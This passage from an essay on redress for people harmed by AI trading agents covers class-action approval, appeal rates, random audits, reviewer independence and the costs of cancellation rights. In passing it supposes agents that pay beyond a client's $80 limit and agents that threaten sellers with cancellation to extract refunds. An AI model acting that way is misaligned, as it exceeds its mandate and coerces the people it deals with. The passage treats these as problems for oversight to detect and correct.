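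The tenants' agent could therefore choose the heating and still pass this test, as long as it had honestly weighed everyone's interests. It would fail if it had ignored the three because of their race, or because the landlord was paying its maker. Workers often struggle to prove why a union did something, but a tenant may find it easier to prove why software did, because an investigator can run the name and commission tests described earlier.

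### A judge's approval

Class actions come with an outside reviewer. One or a few people sue on behalf of everybody in a similar position, and the class's lawyers negotiate with the defendant. Because most members never take part, Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a judge to approve a settlement that would bind them. Its current wording mostly dates from an amendment in December 2018. The process works as follows:

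1. The parties give the judge enough information to decide whether approval is likely.
2. If it is, the judge orders reasonable notice to every member whom the settlement would bind.
3. Members can object and explain what is wrong. In a typical class action for money, they can also opt out, which means giving up their share and keeping the right to sue separately.
4. The judge holds a hearing and decides whether the settlement is fair, reasonable and adequate.
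5. The judge approves or rejects it, but can't rewrite the terms. An objector can appeal against an approval.

At the hearing, the judge has to consider whether the class had adequate representation and whether the parties negotiated at arm's length. The judge must also weigh the value of the payments against the cost, risk and delay of a trial, and consider whether the settlement treats class members equitably relative to each other. The three tenants would need that last test. A judge applying it might refuse to approve the heating until the seven stayers agreed to pay the others about $17 a month each. Neither a majority vote nor the duty of fair representation would require those payments.

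The weakness is that by the time of the hearing, both sides usually want the judge to approve the deal. The judge depends on objectors to point out problems, and very few people object. In *The Role of Opt-Outs and Objectors in Class Action Litigation* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller found that on average fewer than 1% of class members opted out and about 1% objected.

When few class members object to a settlement or opt out, it is probably because most didn't read the notice or had too little at stake, though lawyers sometimes present the low numbers as evidence that the class is satisfied. Someone owed $30 has little reason to opt out and sue alone. The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) looked at settlements in which people had to file a claim to get paid. Weighted by the number of people notified, only 4% did. When so few people claim money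 they are entitled to, the lack of objections is weak evidence that they like the terms.

Opting out also works better for money than for shared goods. A member of a class action can refuse the settlement cheque and sue separately. But if a tenant opts out of a new boiler, her building still gets it, and the landlord doesn't have to offer her the $40 rent cut instead.

### Eight corrected deals out of a hundred

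A marketplace's appeal system can look better than it is because many clients who get bad deals never appeal. Suppose agents make 100 bad deals. The clients notice 20 of them and appeal against 10, and the reviewer corrects 8, which is 80% of the appealed deals but only 8% of the bad ones.

| Stage | Deals | Share of the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad deals | 100 | |
| Noticed | 20 | 20% |
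| Appealed | 10 | 50% |
| Corrected | 8 | 80% |

The marketplace could report that 80% of appeals succeed, while 92% of the bad deals stand. The share corrected is the product of the three rates:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.08

A perfect reviewer would raise the number of corrections from 8 to 10. Getting everyone who notices a bad deal to appeal would raise it to 16, and so would doubling the share of clients who notice. If clients noticed every bad deal and the appeal and success rates stayed the same, the reviewer would correct 40. In practice, the success rate might fall, because the extra appeals could involve less obvious mistakes.

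American health insurance offers a real example. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in 2025 that private Medicare Advantage plans had fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the denials, and insurers overturned 81.7% of those in full or in part. We can't conclude that the same share of the other denials was wrong, because people probably appealed when they had a strong case. But patients are at least told about a denial. Nobody tells the buyer of a $92 bicycle that she could have paid $72, and in Project Deal people didn't seem to notice that they had the weaker agent.

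A low appeal rate can therefore mean that the deals are excellent or that they are terrible and nobody notices. To tell which, an evaluator has to examine deals that nobody complained about. Suppose a marketplace has handled 10,000 deals and corrected 80. An evaluator checks 400 of the 10,000 at random and finds that 40, or 10%, were bad. Allowing for sampling error, roughly 7% to 13% of all the deals were bad, or about 700 to 1,300. The appeal system therefore corrected about 6% to 11% of the bad deals.

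An experiment could show why clients don't appeal bad deals. The marketplace could tell one random group of clients what similar goods sold for, give a second group an appeal form that their software had already filled in, and leave a third group alone. If the first group makes many more successful appeals than the third, clients weren't noticing their bad deals. If the second group does, clients had noticed but were put off by the paperwork.

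Counting deals can also make the system look worse than it is, since people are more likely to notice large losses. If the eight corrected deals had cost clients $40 each and the other 92 had cost $5 each, the system would have recovered $320 of $780, or 41% of the money. An evaluator should report the share of bad deals corrected, the share of money recovered, and the number of sound deals the reviewer wrongly undid, because those mistakes harm the counterparty.

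### Slow reviews and friendly reviewers

The bicycle buyer may lose more by waiting than she can recover. Suppose she has to leave the bicycle unused while a reviewer considers her complaint, and spends $3 a day on the bus. After seven days she has spent $21 to recover at most the $20 difference between $92 and $72. The evaluator should measure the time from the deal to the refund, not just the time the reviewer spends on the file, and should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median. The evaluator should also check whether the shop's $100 bicycle is still for sale when the process ends.

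An independent reviewer has nothing to gain from either decision. A marketplace that earns a commission on completed sales has a reason to let them stand, and so does a reviewer who wants more work from the marketplace. In 2009, the National Arbitration Forum, then a major American arbitration company, stopped taking consumer cases after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding financial ties to the debt collection industry. The consumer group Public Citizen had found that the company's arbitrators in California decided 94% of cases for businesses. That percentage alone doesn't prove bias, since many of the consumers may have owed the money. A better test is to send outside reviewers a random sample of the same files, with the names and original decisions removed, and compare their decisions with the originals.

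Using a language model as the reviewer would make appeals much faster. But if the reviewer is the same model that made the deal, or a closely related one, it may accept the same reasoning that led to the deal. The evaluator can check the reviewer by adding case files with known mistakes and counting how many it catches.

An independent body can help only if it has power over both sides. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed by what many agents do together can reach someone with the authority to put it right. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. If the buyer's agent belongs to one company and the seller's to another, each company can discipline its own agent, but neither may be able to cancel the sale.

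### What a way out costs the seller

A right to cancel helps the buyer, but it makes the deal worth less to the seller. Suppose there is a probability *q* that she cancels, and that each cancellation costs him *c* dollars before he can sell to the dealer for $60. The lowest price he should accept is then

60 + *c* × *q*/(1 − *q*)

If a cancellation costs a seller $10 in time and wear, and 10% of buyers cancel, his reservation price rises by $1.11. If 30% cancel, it rises by $4.29. If the dealer's offer expires while he waits, a cancellation costs him the full $60, and even a 10% risk raises his reservation price by $6.67. Buyers who never cancel pay part of that increase for the benefit of those who do.

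Agents could make it easier to abuse the right to cancel. An agent could buy five bicycles, let its client try them all, and return four. Or it could complete a purchase at $92 and then write that its client will cancel unless the seller refunds $8. The seller would lose $10 from a cancellation, so he might well agree, even though the buyer never intended to return anything. A person would rarely bother over $8, but software can send the message after every purchase.

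Making buyers pay to return goods, as EU law normally does, discourages some abuse of the right to cancel. A marketplace could also limit how often each client can cancel, though that would hurt honest people with an unreliable agent. Class actions have a similar problem. Some objectors used to delay settlements until the lawyers paid them to drop their objections. Since 2018, the judge has had to approve any such payment.

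A shorter review period lowers the seller's risk. Two agents can agree in seconds, so a 24-hour pause before payment would give the client time to check the price against a list of comparable sales, and the dealer would probably keep the offer open. But a client who works double shifts may miss the deadline, and a day is too short to discover that a bicycle has a cracked frame. Clients could have a short deadline for backing out over the price and a much longer one for reporting hidden defects.

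### Paying clients who never complained

Compensation doesn't have to involve the seller. If the agent pays $85 despite an $80 limit, its maker could refund the buyer $5. She keeps the bicycle, the seller keeps his money, and the company that could have prevented the mistake pays for it. This works less well if she didn't want the bicycle at all, because she would still be left with it after the refund. Requiring such refunds would also make companies raise their fees or build more cautious agents that turn down good deals.

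Random audits can help the 80 clients in the earlier example who noticed nothing. Suppose a marketplace audits 200 of the 10,000 deals that one company's agents made, and finds that clients lost an average of $12 per deal compared with a reference agent. If the standard deviation is $20, the 95% confidence interval for the average loss is about $9 to $15. The company could pay each of the 10,000 clients $9 without anyone filing a complaint. If each audit took an hour at $30, the audits would cost $6,000, or 60 cents for each of the 10,000 deals.

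The $12 depends on the choice of reference agent, and the company would dispute it. Breaches of the mandate are much easier to audit, since software can compare every price with the client's limit without sampling. Equal payments also give money to clients who did well and too little to those who did worst, so people with large losses would still need an individual appeal.

An audit can also cover people who have no right to appeal. The 50 neighbours woken by the night deliveries aren't parties to the contract, so they can't ratify it, withdraw from it or opt out of it, but an auditor can still interview them.
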